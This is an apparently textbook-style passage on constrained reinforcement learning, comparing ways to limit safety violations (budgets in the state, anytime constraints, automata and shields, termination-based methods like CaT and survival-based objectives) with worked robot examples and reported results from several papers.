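If the designer permits no violations, it doesn't matter whether the limit is on the expected number of violations or the probability of any violation, because limiting either to 0 means that violations never happen.

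### Fuel use and toxic releases

For fuel use, a limit on the expected total is usually right. A company that runs a fleet of delivery vehicles pays for every litre, and two trips that use 8 and 12 litres cost the same as two that use 10 each, so it makes sense to let an economical trip offset a wasteful one. A limit on the probability of using more than 10 litres would treat 10.1 litres and 40 litres as equally bad, so the driver would have no reason to save fuel after passing 10 litres. If a vehicle could run out of fuel on the road, the company also needs a limit on each trip.

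Suppose an agent controls the valves in a chemical plant, and any release of toxic gas forces the operators to evacuate the site. Most of the harm comes from the first release, so it makes sense to limit the probability that any release occurs.

But if people remain nearby, each additional litre of gas can injure more of them. A limit on only the probability of any violation does not discourage an agent that has released one litre from releasing another hundred. The designer should also limit the expected amount released, which a Lagrangian method can enforce with a second multiplier.

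The gas concentration in the workers' air needs a step-wise limit, because if the air is poisonous above some threshold, an hour of clean air in the afternoon doesn't make up for ten minutes above it in the morning. Neither the daily average nor the total released would show that the concentration had exceeded the threshold.

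## Keeping a record of past violations

An agent can act optimally under a cumulative-cost constraint without remembering its past violations, because the limit applies only to the average over runs. If the designer instead limits the total cost in every run, or the probability that the total exceeds a threshold, the agent needs to know how much cost it has already accumulated.

Suppose the delivery robot is allowed to scrape walls at most 3 times per run. Near the end of its route, it reaches a junction between a wide corridor and a narrow one. The wide corridor is safe. The narrow one saves time worth 10 points, but it has two tight doorframes, each with a 50% chance of a scrape. The robot reaches the junction with no scrapes in 90% of runs and with 2 scrapes in the other 10%.

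If the robot has no scrapes so far, it should take the narrow corridor, because its total can't go above 2. If it already has 2 scrapes, the narrow corridor has a 25% chance of bringing the total to 4, so it has to take the wide one. A policy based only on the robot's position has to treat both cases the same way. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the robot would sometimes take the narrow corridor after 2 scrapes and could break the limit. Under such a policy, the robot therefore has to take the wide corridor every time, and it loses an average of 9 points per run.

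Tolerating a small risk narrows the gap but does not close it. If the designer accepts a 1% chance of more than 3 scrapes, a robot that sees only its position can take the narrow corridor 40% of the time, since $0.4 \times 0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.01$, and gains 4 points on average. A robot that also records its scrapes can take the corridor every time if it has had none and 40% of the time if it has had 2, for an average gain of 9.4 points.

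*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) uses a simpler example to prove that an agent may need a record of past damage. An agent in a single state can go left, which earns a reward and does one unit of damage, or right, which ends the run. If it may do at most $\Delta$ units of damage, it should go left $\Delta$ times and then right. A policy based on the state alone has to go right immediately, because with any fixed nonzero probability of going left, the damage could exceed $\Delta$.

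Giving the agent the time step would be enough in this example, because each move to the left does exactly one unit of damage. When the damage is random, the agent can't work out the total from the time step. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) proves that policies based on the state and the time step can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy, even with one state, two actions and two steps.

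### Adding the budget to the state

The remedy is to make the remaining budget $k$ part of the state. It starts at $\Delta$ and falls by 1 at every violation:

$$k_0 = \Delta, \qquad k_{t+1} = k_t - v_t.$$

The agent now chooses its action based on the augmented state $(s_t, k_t)$, and a violation is forbidden only when $k_t = 0$, because it would take the budget below zero. The budget can fall below zero only once, so the designer can calculate the probability of this event as a halting risk.

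Write $F(s,k)$ for the probability of exceeding the budget. It is 1 if $k$ is negative, and otherwise

$$F(s,k) = \mathbb{E}\big[F(s',\, k - v(s))\big].$$

For example, suppose a run passes three doorframes, with a 2% chance of a scrape at each, and the limit is one scrape per run. With no budget left, the risk of exceeding the limit is 0.02 before the third doorframe, 0.0396 before the second and 0.0588 before the first, as for the three stairwells. With a remaining budget of 1, the risk before the third doorframe is 0, because one more scrape is allowed. Before the second it is $0.02 \times 0.02 = 0.0004$, and before the first it is $0.02 \times 0.0396 + 0.98 \times 0.0004 = 0.0012$. The violation flag is the smallest version of this record, for a budget of 0.

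Castellano and colleagues prove that policies based on the augmented state can do as well as policies that use the entire history, but augmenting the state enlarges the state space. A budget of 25 multiplies the number of states by 26, and separate budgets of 25 for three types of violation multiply it by $26^3 = 17{,}576$. A neural network needs only one extra input per budget, but it still has to learn how to act at each value of that input.

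Ending the episode when the budget runs out doesn't enforce the limit by itself. McMahan and Zhu point out that in some earlier methods the agent keeps the reward it earned before the cutoff, which gives it a reason to exceed the budget. The designer also has to rule out the forbidden event, limit its probability or penalize it heavily.

### The smallest safe budget

Some actions are safe only with enough budget left. Castellano and colleagues define $k_*(s,a)$ as the smallest budget with which an agent can take action $a$ in state $s$ and be certain of staying within the limit. At the junction, $k_*$ is 2 for the narrow corridor and 0 for the wide one. A robot with 3 scrapes left can choose either, while a robot with 1 left must take the wide corridor. A policy stays within the limit if and only if it never takes an action whose $k_*$ exceeds the remaining budget.

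The smallest safe budget satisfies an equation much like Bellman's:

$$k_*(s,a) = \max_{s'}\Big[d(s,a,s') + \min_{a'} k_*(s',a')\Big].$$

Here $s'$ ranges over the possible next states, and $d$ is 1 if the move to $s'$ might do damage and 0 otherwise. The equation uses the worst outcome instead of the average one, on the assumption that the agent then acts as safely as possible. It has many solutions, because adding the same number to every budget in one solution gives another. Castellano and colleagues prove that starting with every budget at 0 and applying the equation repeatedly leads to the smallest solution, which is the correct one.

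An agent can learn these budgets from relatively little data, since it only needs to know which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are. If every possible outcome has a probability of at least $\mu$, then $\frac{1}{\mu}\log\frac{2|S|^2|A|}{\delta}$ samples of each action in each state are enough to find them all with probability $1-\delta$. With 100 states, 4 actions, $\mu = 0.02$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is about 714 samples of each action in each state. But the agent has to be able to sample any action in any state, which is easy in a simulator and usually impossible with a real robot.

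Ignoring probabilities also makes the limit very strict. A corridor with 100 doorframes and a 2% chance of a scrape at each needs a budget of 100, though the robot scrapes only 2 on average. If every route has a small risk at each step and no maximum length, no finite budget is enough.

In return, the agent's total damage becomes predictable. In the left-or-right example with $\Delta = 5$, the best policy always does 5 units of damage. If the limit of 5 applies only to the expected damage, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. It earns the same average reward but does more than 5 units of damage in about a third of runs.

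### Budgets that must hold at every moment

If costs can't be negative, keeping the final total within budget also keeps the total within budget throughout the run. This changes when the agent can earn some of its budget back. A van that refuels on the way may finish with half a tank, but that doesn't help if it ran dry before reaching the filling station. McMahan and Zhu study this kind of limit, which they call an anytime constraint:

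$$\Pr\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{j} c_t \le B \ \text{ for every } j\Big) = 1.$$

Finding the best policy is NP-complete, even with a single state, two actions and known whole-number costs. The proof again uses the knapsack problem. At each step the agent either takes an item or leaves it, with the item's value as the reward and its weight as the cost. With two or more budgets, even finding a policy that stays within all of them is NP-hard. By contrast, linear programming can efficiently find the best policy under a limit on the expected total cost.

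The difficulty in these results comes from how many different totals the costs can produce. A run of $H$ steps has only $H+1$ possible violation counts, so the augmented problem stays manageable for non-halting risks with one budget for violations. McMahan and Zhu prove more generally that their method is efficient if the costs need few enough digits. The method starts from a total of 0 and adds only the combinations of state and total that the agent can reach without an action that might immediately break the budget.

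When costs are finer, rounding the running total down reduces the number of possible values. The resulting policy gets at least as much reward as the best policy that strictly obeys the budget, but may exceed it by a small amount that the designer chooses. This method is efficient as long as individual costs aren't too large.

### Training with a remaining budget

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) puts the budget into a wrapper around the training environment, so almost any reinforcement learning algorithm can use it. The wrapper gives the agent its remaining budget as an extra input. It leaves the task's objective unchanged while the budget lasts and applies a fixed penalty $n$ at every step after the budget falls below zero.

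With an infinite $n$, any policy with a finite expected cost stays within budget with probability 1. Training needs a finite $n$, for which this guarantee doesn't hold. Sootla and colleagues prove that the best achievable value approaches that of the infinite case as $n$ grows, but in practice a large $n$ can disrupt training. In a double-pendulum balancing task, raising $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high safety costs, but the number rose again at 10,000 and 100,000.

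On a simpler pendulum task, three standard algorithms with the wrapper stayed within budget in all test runs, while Lagrangian versions sometimes exceeded it. The tests used 100 runs, too few to rule out a failure rate of 3%. In Safety Gym, a few runs with the wrapper exceeded the budget. The Lagrangian method exceeded it regularly but got a higher average reward.

The most informative experiment removed the budget from the agent's input but kept the penalty. On the double pendulum, the agent became too cautious, leaving much of its budget unused and doing the task considerably worse. On the simpler pendulum, removing the input did little harm, because every test run started from nearly the same position and so used up the budget at a similar rate. This fits the junction example, where the record matters only because the robot can arrive with different numbers of scrapes.

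Since the budget is an input, a designer can change it after training. Agents trained with a budget of 60 performed about as well with budgets of 40 and 80 as agents trained for those budgets, though a few runs exceeded the budget. Agents trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 complied better. Agents can still commit violations during training, which Sootla and colleagues list as a limitation.

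### Limits on the worst runs

A designer may want to limit the average cost of the worst runs instead of every run. For this case, *Risk-Aware Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Non-Stationary Policies* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gives the agent a different record, which ranks its cost so far against its usual costs on reaching the same state. A rank of 0.9 means this run has cost more so far than 90% of such runs. One network learns the distribution of past costs and supplies the rank, and another learns the distribution of future costs.

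A small example with 10 steps and a cost limit of 15 shows the value of keeping a record of past violations. The table gives the best return found with and without the record.

| What the limit of 15 applies to | State only | State and rank |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of all runs | 15.00 | 15.00 |
| Average cost of the worst half | 12.07 | 14.40 |
| Average cost of the worst tenth | 9.40 | 13.93 |

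The record is useless for a limit on the overall average and becomes more valuable as the limit focuses on fewer runs.

Yang and colleagues' algorithm, RAC, breaks the limit on whole runs into a limit at each state. They prove that an updated policy exceeds the original limit by an amount that shrinks to zero as the updates get smaller, provided the policy changes smoothly with the rank. They acknowledge that the limits at each state may rule out better policies.

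The experiments suggest that this caution can greatly reduce return. In two Safety Gym tasks with a limit of 25, RAC met every version of the limit. But when the limit applied to the worst tenth of runs, its return on the car task was -28.8, too low to show much about how to combine safety with usefulness. A rival method that exceeded the limit had a return of 5.1.

RAC did better in a simulated drone task, where it had no violations and the highest return of the constrained methods. When the task was to share work between servers, it exceeded a budget that was meant to be absolute in 11.8% of runs, compared with 46.2% for a Lagrangian method and at least 83% for Sauté RL. Sauté RL's results depended heavily on $n$. In the drone task, two values led to violations in every run, while a third prevented them but gave a far lower return. Sootla and colleagues had found only small differences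 between values of $n$, so a designer probably can't rely on one setting for a new task.

### Violations that are patterns over time

Some rules forbid a sequence of events rather than any single state or action. Suppose a robot may drive through mud and may enter a sterile room, but has to wash its wheels in between. Whether entering the room is a violation depends on what the robot did earlier, and counting past violations doesn't help because driving through mud isn't a violation.

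A finite automaton can keep the necessary record. It has a fixed set of memory states and a rule for moving between them after each event:

| Memory state | After mud | After washing | After entering the sterile room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Muddy | Clean | Clean |
| Muddy | Muddy | Clean | Violated |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

The designer adds the memory state to the robot's state, as with a remaining budget. Breaking the rule then means reaching "Violated", so the standard methods for halting risk apply. A budget of $\Delta$ violations is an automaton that counts down. Rules of this type are called regular safety properties. Every run that breaks one does so at a definite step, after which nothing can undo the violation, and a finite automaton can recognise that step.

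An automaton can still need many memory states. For example, a rule that the robot must return within 30 steps of collecting a parcel needs one for each step of the countdown. The automaton above also records only the first violation, so a designer who cares about repeated violations has to count them separately or reset the automaton.

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses such automata to protect an agent during training. It trains one policy to earn reward and a backup policy to minimise the probability of ever breaking the rule. When the first policy proposes an action, a shield estimates the risk of taking that action and then following the backup. If the risk is too high, the backup acts instead.

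Recovery RL, the earlier method that RECREG builds on, estimates the risk of continuing with both policies. It may therefore reject an action that would be safe if the backup took over immediately afterwards. RECREG also gives rejected actions a value of 0 when it trains the reward-seeking policy, so the policy learns to stop proposing them.

To keep the total risk below $\epsilon$, the shield applies a limit $\epsilon_t$ at each step, and these limits add up to at most $\epsilon$. Goodall and Belardinelli's theorem says that this is enough if the backup's own risk is below $\epsilon$ at the start. But those conditions appear to allow more risk than the theorem claims. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 5% and a run has 11 steps, so each step's limit is about 0.45%. The robot first passes an unavoidable doorframe with a 4% chance of a scrape, then ten junctions, each with a safe route and a shortcut that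 has a 0.4% chance of one. The backup's risk at the start is 4%, and the shield permits every shortcut, so the total risk is

$$1 - 0.96 \times 0.996^{10} \approx 0.078.$$

The total can't exceed the backup's initial risk plus the sum of the step limits, which is at most $2\epsilon$. A designer could restore the intended guarantee by subtracting the backup's initial risk from $\epsilon$ before dividing the rest among the steps.

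Any guarantee holds from the first episode if the designer knows the transition probabilities. If RECREG has to estimate them, it first needs on the order of $(H/\epsilon')^2\,|S|$ visits to each state-action pair, ignoring a logarithmic factor, where $H$ is how far ahead it looks and $\epsilon'$ is smaller than the step limit. For $H = 10$, $\epsilon' = 0.01$ and 100 states, that is 100 million visits per pair. If RECREG learns the risk directly, without a model, the guarantee holds only once learning has converged.

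The method needed much less data than this in practice. In small simulated environments, the versions of RECREG met the safety target in almost all cases, and most of the exceptions were in the larger environments. Goodall and Belardinelli also compared the version that is given the transition probabilities with ProbShield, which divides the permitted risk among possible next states. RECREG earned more reward in all four environments. Each method missed the safety target in one of them, by no more than the margin of error.

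They then tested a neural network version of RECREG on Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers. One rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. RECREG earned more reward than the other methods while keeping violations low. This version replaces the explicit automaton with a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the past from step to step and learns to track the rule. Its safety therefore depends on how accurate that network is.

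### Learning the rule from labelled runs

Sometimes people can recognise an unsafe run but can't write down the rule it breaks. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, train a recurrent network on runs and parts of runs labelled safe or unsafe. At each step the network updates its summary $h$ of the past and estimates the probability that the step is safe. Multiplying these estimates gives the probability that the whole run is safe.

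The policy receives both $h$ and the current state, so $h$ serves the same purpose as the automaton's memory. In Low and Kumar's experiments, a policy without $h$ couldn't fully comply with the rule, even though it trained with the same safety network.

A later method by the same researchers, TraCeS, learns from these labels when both the costs and the budget are unknown. Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, score each step by how much it changes the estimated probability that the run is safe so far:

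$$q_t = \frac{P(\text{safe up to step } t)}{P(\text{safe up to step } t-1)}.$$

If the estimate goes from 0.95 to 0.94 and then to 0.20, the last two scores are 0.99 and 0.21, so the method assigns most of the blame to the last step. It assumes that the probability never rises, which means an agent can't make up for an earlier violation.

TraCeS sets a target of at least 90% safe runs. To use a standard Lagrangian algorithm, it replaces this target with a requirement that the expected sum of $\log q_t$ be at least $\log 0.9 = -0.105$. Without discounting, meeting this limit guarantees the target according to the network's estimates, but the limit can be much stricter than the target. If the network gives a run a 0.001 probability of being safe, the sum for that run is -6.9, so only about one run in 66 can have such a low probability, even if all the others have a probability of 1. The limit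 becomes stricter as the network's estimates for unsafe runs get closer to zero. TraCeS also applies discounting, which loosens the limit for late violations.

On all 12 simulated tasks, TraCeS kept the average number of violations below the hidden budget of 25. Its returns were often lower than those of a Lagrangian method that was given the costs and the budget, for example 2,885 against 3,313 for a four-legged robot. A simpler model that estimated the costs and the budget as separate numbers failed on several tasks, averaging 284 violations on one.

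These averages don't show whether TraCeS met its own target. The average on a walking task was 24.1, but many runs could still have been above 25, and the reported measures don't include the fraction of safe runs. The labels also came from a script that applied the hidden rule perfectly. In eight of the tasks, TraCeS used roughly 2,700 to 5,800 labelled runs per task, in addition to an existing dataset for its initial training. People would need a lot of time to label that many runs, and would make mistakes.

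The network learned something close to the hidden budget. Its penalties were small while the agent committed no violations, and were usually largest just after the 25th violation. They then shrank, so an agent that had already gone over budget had less reason to avoid the next violation.

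## Treating a continuing violation as if it had ended the episode

An agent that records its past violations can follow a budget, but it must learn how to act at every value of the record. A designer who wants as few violations as possible can more simply treat each violation during training as the end of the episode. The agent then loses the reward it would have earned afterwards, so the delivery robot avoids wall scrapes for the same reason it avoids the stairwell.

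A copy of the environment in which violations are absorbing gives the exact probability that a fixed policy commits at least one violation. Training in such a copy is riskier, because the agent adapts its policy to the copy and then has to act in the real environment.

### Early-terminated decision processes

*Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) turns a constrained MDP with a cost limit $C$ into an ordinary MDP. The agent earns its usual reward while its total cost is at most $C$. Once the total exceeds $C$, the agent receives a termination reward $r_e$ and the process moves to an absorbing state.

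They prove that if actions have no random effects and $r_e$ is low enough, the best policy is the same in both problems. A policy that stays within the limit earns the same return either way. One that breaks it earns what it collected before the cutoff plus $r_e$, and a low enough $r_e$ makes this worse than the best return within the limit.

Suppose the robot can earn 20 points without touching any walls, or take a route on which it collects 38 points and then scrapes a wall. With $r_e = 0$, it takes the second route, because it has already collected most of the reward when the episode ends. To prevent this, $r_e$ has to be below $-18$.

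When actions have random effects, $r_e$ can also be too low. If every useful route carries a 2% chance of a scrape, an $r_e$ of $-2{,}000$ lowers the robot's return by 40 points on average, so it does better by staying at the loading dock. The designer is then choosing how heavily to penalize violations, as in a Lagrangian method.

Sun and colleagues argue that an agent doesn't need to learn how to continue after a violation, because an ideal policy never commits one. Stopping early also saves training steps. For environments without randomness, they prove that the worst-case loss of reward is at least $|S|/(|S|-|S_c|+1)$ times as large without termination as with it, where $S$ is the set of all states and $S_c$ is the set of forbidden ones. With 1,000 states, 400 of them forbidden, the ratio is 1.66. But they assume that an agent can never leave $S_c$ once it enters, which isn't true of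 a robot that scrapes a wall and drives on.

Early termination also limits which states the agent visits. In a simulated room with lava along its edges, a random agent whose episodes end at the lava mostly visits states near its starting point. To help the agent handle unfamiliar states, Sun and colleagues add a recurrent network that summarises its last few steps. In a maze with lava, their agent succeeded in 10 of 10 attempts on the easy version and 8 of 10 on the hard one. A Lagrangian version of PPO succeeded in 3 of 10 on the easy version and 1 of 10 on the hard one.

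For tasks with a budget of violations, Sun and colleagues set the budget to zero during training and end the episode at the first violation. In a car navigation task, this produced more reward and fewer violations than giving the agent its remaining budget as an input, apparently because the stricter problem was easier to learn. The stricter problem can't be solved if every useful policy has to commit some violations, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation can fail when the budget is too small.

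### Losing part of the future

*CaT* (Constraints as Terminations; Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) trained a four-legged robot with more than 60 constraint terms, including limits on joint torque, contact force and posture. When any violation ended all future reward, the robot earned no reward, presumably because an untrained robot breaks at least one of so many limits almost all the time.

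In CaT, a violation ends future reward only with some probability $\delta$, which increases with the size of the violation:

$$\delta = \max_i\; p_i^{\max}\,\min\!\Big(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\,1\Big).$$

Here $c_i^+$ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit $i$, $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest recent excess, and $p_i^{\max}$ is a cap that the designer sets. Suppose the cap is 0.25, the running average is 40 newtons, and the robot pushes against a wall with 10 newtons more force than the limit allows. Then $\delta = 0.25 \times 10/40 = 0.0625$.

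The algorithm multiplies the current reward and all later ones by $1-\delta$, here 0.9375, which gives the same expected return as ending the reward at random with probability $\delta$. The simulator doesn't reset, so the robot keeps moving and the algorithm keeps collecting data. In PPO, the change takes a few lines of code.

The robot has a reason to recover if each step in violation removes only part of its future reward. Suppose it is leaning against a wall, where it earns nothing, and backing off leads to a state worth 40 points. If every step against the wall removes all future reward, backing off and staying are both worth 0. If each step instead removes a quarter of future reward ($\delta = 0.25$), with $\gamma = 0.99$, backing off now is worth $0.75 \times 0.99 \times 40 = 29.7$, while leaning for one more step first is worth 22.1.

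If the designer actually ended the episode at the wall, the training data would also contain no examples of backing off. Sun and colleagues reply that an ideal policy has no use for such examples, but this holds only if the trained robot never touches a wall, and a passer-by could push it into one.

Chane-Sane and colleagues set the cap to 1 for foot contact force and for collisions of the robot's knees or body. For the other constraints, they raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training so that the robot could explore early on. Averaged over four training runs in simulation on flat ground, CaT earned a total reward of 683 and exceeded a torque limit 0.5% of the time, compared with 593 and 8% for a rival constrained method. A real robot using policies trained with CaT also got over stairs, a steep slope and a high platform.

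The formula uses only the largest $\delta$, so a smaller violation on the same step adds no penalty. The running average falls as the robot improves, so pushing 10 newtons too hard brings a larger penalty late in training than early on. This keeps the penalty from fading, but it also changes the objective during training.

### One scale for several phases

The running average causes trouble when a task has phases with very different demands. In *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated spacecraft to approach a tumbling piece of debris, press its two arms against opposite faces, and stop the rotation. A speed that is safe during the approach is far too high while the arms are pressing on the debris.

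CaT compares each violation with the largest excess anywhere in the task. Suppose the spacecraft exceeds a speed limit by up to 0.2 metres per second during the approach and by 0.002 while pressing. If $\delta$ is capped at 0.25, the violation while pressing gives $\delta = 0.0025$, so the agent keeps 99.75% of its future reward even if that small movement could loosen its grip. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues found that such a constraint has almost no effect in the phase where precision matters most.

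They split the constraint into a loose limit that always applies and a tight one that applies only during contact, each with its own running average. If the largest recent excess over the tight limit is 0.002, $\delta$ rises to 0.25. They report that a single shared constraint failed as predicted. The full system succeeded in 99.5% of 1,000 simulated trials, but it also used the distance to the debris to adjust the rewards and limit the arms, so this figure doesn't measure the benefit of the split alone.

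### Stochastic decision horizons

CaT doesn't let the designer state how many violations are acceptable. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues work out which limit this kind of method represents. They give each state and action a continuation probability $\alpha$, which is 1 if there is no violation and lower if there is one. CaT's $1-\delta$ is one way to choose it. The reward becomes $\alpha r$ and the discount factor becomes $\gamma\alpha$:

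$$Q(s,a) = \alpha(s,a)\,r(s,a) + \gamma\,\alpha(s,a)\,\mathbb{E}[Q(s',a')].$$

Since $\gamma\alpha$ is never larger than $\gamma$, the update is still a contraction.

Their experiments use $\alpha = e^{-\lambda c}$, where $c$ is the size of the violation and $\lambda$ sets how much it matters. With $\lambda = 1$ and $c = 0.5$, $\alpha$ is 0.607. Suppose the step earns 10 points, the next state is worth 40, and $\gamma = 0.99$. Without a violation, the step is worth $10 + 0.99 \times 40 = 49.6$. With the violation, the reward is 6.07 and the discount factor is 0.600, so the step is worth $6.07 + 0.600 \times 40 = 30.1$. The violation reduces the discounted return from that step on by 39%.

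A second violation of the same size takes another 39% of what remains. Earlier violations multiply the value of every option by the same number, so they don't change which option is best. So the robot doesn't need a violation flag, and it is as careful after its first scrape as before. But it also can't follow a budget, because that would require acting differently after a scrape.

The penalty for a scrape depends on how much reward the robot still expects. It is 19.5 points for the violation above, but it would be only 0.39 if the robot had 1 point left to earn. A Lagrangian method would apply the same penalty in both cases, which seems more sensible if the harm is a scratched wall.

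### The constraint and its multiplier

To see what the method constrains, imagine that the agent survives each step with probability $\alpha$. Let $B_t$ be 1 if it has survived every step up to and including $t$, and 0 otherwise. The run also stops at the random time $T_\gamma$ that discounting represents. The problem is then

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[B_{T_\gamma} r_{T_\gamma}] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr(B_{T_\gamma}=1) \ge \rho,$$

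where the designer chooses the required survival probability $\rho$. "Survival" exists only in this calculation, and the real robot keeps driving.

A Lagrangian method adds $\eta\big(\Pr(B_{T_\gamma}=1) - \rho\big)$ to the objective, where $\eta \ge 0$ is the multiplier. Since $B$ is either 0 or 1, its probability of being 1 equals its mean, so the objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[B_{T_\gamma} r_{T_\gamma}] + \eta\,\mathbb{E}[B_{T_\gamma}] - \eta\rho \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[B_{T_\gamma}(r_{T_\gamma}+\eta)\big] - \eta\rho.$$

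The last term is the same for every policy, so the multiplier acts as a constant bonus added to every reward until the first violation. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the bonus is worth 10 points over an infinite run without violations, and the violation in the example removes 3.9 of them.

One multiplier is enough no matter how many types of violation affect $\alpha$. A designer who needs a particular $\rho$ can train a second critic to estimate the survival probability and adjust $\eta$ until the policy meets $\rho$. Otherwise, the designer can fix $\eta$. If the reward already contains a positive constant, the agent has a reason to survive even with $\eta = 0$.

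Because of discounting, the constraint gives late violations little weight. If every violation sets $\alpha$ to 0 and a policy always commits its first one 300 steps after the start, the policy's survival probability with $\gamma = 0.99$ is still $1 - 0.99^{300} = 0.95$.

### Two ways of continuing

Many algorithms penalize the agent for actions that a reference policy would rarely choose, which keeps its behaviour varied or stops it from changing too quickly. Milosevic and colleagues point out that the designer must decide whether these penalties still apply after a failed continuation.

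In the absorbing-state version, a failure ends both later decisions and later reward, so the agent incurs no charge for those decisions. After the violation in the example, the charge for the next decision has a weight of 0.60 instead of 0.99. Under virtual termination, a failure ends only the reward credit, so the agent continues making decisions and the next charge keeps its weight of 0.99. In the experiments, the simulator doesn't reset after a violation in either version.

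The absorbing-state version can give the agent a reason to stop. In one example, an agent in a single state can either continue, for a reward of 0.4, or stop. The reference policy chooses each half the time. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the best policy continues with probability 0.707 at each decision.

Standard implementations leave out a constant part of the penalty, here $\log 2 = 0.69$ per decision, because it's normally the same for every policy. In this example, an agent can avoid the constant by stopping, so leaving it out gives the wrong value for the best probability of continuing (0.984).

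Milosevic and colleagues built the absorbing-state version, AS-SAC, on soft actor-critic, an algorithm that encourages varied behaviour. They built the virtual-termination version, VT-MPO, on MPO, which limits how far each update moves the policy. Both versions store raw rewards and violation sizes, so they can reuse old experience when $\lambda$ changes.

### Learning to walk

Milosevic and colleagues tested VT-MPO on simulated human bodies, the most detailed with 90 muscles. The reward was 1 minus muscular effort. Violations included walking too slowly or too fast, hitting the ground with more than 1.3 times body weight, and straining the joints. These violations are signs that the gait is getting worse, so a budget for them would make little sense.

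They compared VT-MPO with Effort Weight Adaptation (EWA), which adjusts the penalty on effort during training. The table gives the best match with human walking, averaged over three training runs, and the number of training steps needed to reach it. Neither method uses this measure in training.

| Muscles in the model | VT-MPO | EWA |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 75.9% at 4 million | 75.8% at 20 million |
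| 22 | 70.1% at 31 million | 69.3% at 41 million |
| 90 | 62.9% at 21 million | 64.6% at 90 million |

Milosevic and colleagues warn against reading 21 and 90 million steps as the amounts of training the two methods need. The gait match isn't the training objective, so it can peak at any time, and it later declined. They had also searched extensively for the violation limits that gave the most human-like gait. VT-MPO's clearer advantage is its much steadier training.

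AS-SAC came close to a 90% match on the 18-muscle model in its successful runs, but its results varied more. In a simpler test whose only constraint was a minimum speed, it never learned to walk in one of its three runs with the 90-muscle model.

They trained all the walking policies with $\eta = 0$. To check whether this gave too little weight to survival, they also trained the 22-muscle model for survival alone. Its survival probability was 0.683, compared with 0.691 under the normal objective, and its violations were larger. A higher $\eta$ would therefore probably not have helped.

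### Results on tasks with a cost budget

The Safety Gymnasium tasks are a less natural fit because they limit the average total cost to 25. The table gives the return and then the cost after a million training steps. The last column shows a Lagrangian version of MPO, so it's the closest comparison for VT-MPO.

| Task | VT-MPO | AS-SAC | Lagrangian MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 829; 1.3 | 2,779; 0.4 | 543; 33.7 |
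| HalfCheetah | 2,021; 1.6 | 2,608; 0.2 | 2,498; 47.9 |
| Humanoid | 2,683; 0.3 | 5,549; 0.0 | 2,500; 1.1 |
| Hopper | 1,293; 0.2 | 681; 3.5 | 1,269; 76.7 |
| RacecarCircle | 1.0; 7.3 | 26.6; 22.6 | 1.0; 9.8 |
| PointPush | 1.8; 13.4 | -0.3; 80.7 | 2.4; 30.0 |
| PointGoal | 15.6; 59.6 | 25.6; 57.6 | 12.9; 29.5 |
| CarButton | 15.5; 303 | 0.1; 311 | 0.5; 61.8 |

VT-MPO stayed within the cost limit in six tasks, AS-SAC in five and Lagrangian MPO in two. In the first four tasks, VT-MPO and AS-SAC stayed far below the limit, which makes sense because neither method tracks a budget.

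On CarButton, none of the five values of $\lambda$ tested gave a useful return within the cost limit. With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.005, AS-SAC had a return of 11.3 and a cost of 232, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ both the return and the cost were zero. On PointGoal, AS-SAC mostly needed more training. After three million steps, it had a return of 18.1 and a cost of 23.3, though the cost still varied widely between runs.

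### What one survival probability leaves out

If any violation sets $\alpha$ to 0, the agent survives if and only if it has committed no violations. The constraint then limits the probability of at least one violation up to the random stopping time. This is exact even if the real episode continues after a violation.

With $\alpha = e^{-\lambda c}$, the survival probability is instead the mean of $e^{-\lambda G}$, where $G$ is the total cost up to the stopping time. Milosevic and colleagues prove that this number doesn't in general limit the expected cost. Take $\lambda = 1$ and three policies that can incur a cost only on the first step:

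| Cost if a violation occurs | Chance of the violation | Survival probability | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8% | 0.90 | 0.158 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.90 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.90 | 100 |

Once a violation is large enough to bring $\alpha$ close to 0, making it ten times worse has almost no effect on the survival probability. A designer who worries about rare disasters therefore can't rely on this constraint alone.

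The survival probability does limit how often the total cost is large. If the survival probability is $p$, the chance that the total cost reaches $b$ is at most $(1-p)/(1-e^{-\lambda b})$. For $p = 0.9$, $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 3$, this bound is 10.5%.

Survival determines the expected cost in the special case where $G$ follows an exponential distribution with mean $\tau$. The survival probability is then $1/(1+\lambda\tau)$, so limiting one limits the other. Milosevic and colleagues checked how well this held for agents trained without constraints. Ant and HalfCheetah came close and CarButton didn't, which fits the results above. But RacecarCircle also failed the check, and both of their methods met the limit there. In three other tasks, violations were too rare for a clear answer. The check is therefore weak evidence about where the method will work, and they note that failing it doesn't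 mean the method will fail.

Even a low $\alpha$ doesn't block an action. With $\alpha = 0.607$, a violating action that would otherwise be worth 100 points is worth 60.7, so the agent prefers it to a safe action worth 50. Ruling out some actions completely also requires a shield.

### When ending the episode is attractive

Losing the future does not deter a lost robot that gets -1 point per step, just as it would not deter the robot from falling down the stairs. With $\gamma = 0.99$, its future is worth -100. Scraping a wall once multiplies this by $\alpha = 0.607$, improving it to -60.7, and scraping one on every step improves it to -1.5. If a scrape really ended the episode, the robot would do this only once, but under virtual termination the episode continues, so the robot stays lost and keeps damaging walls.

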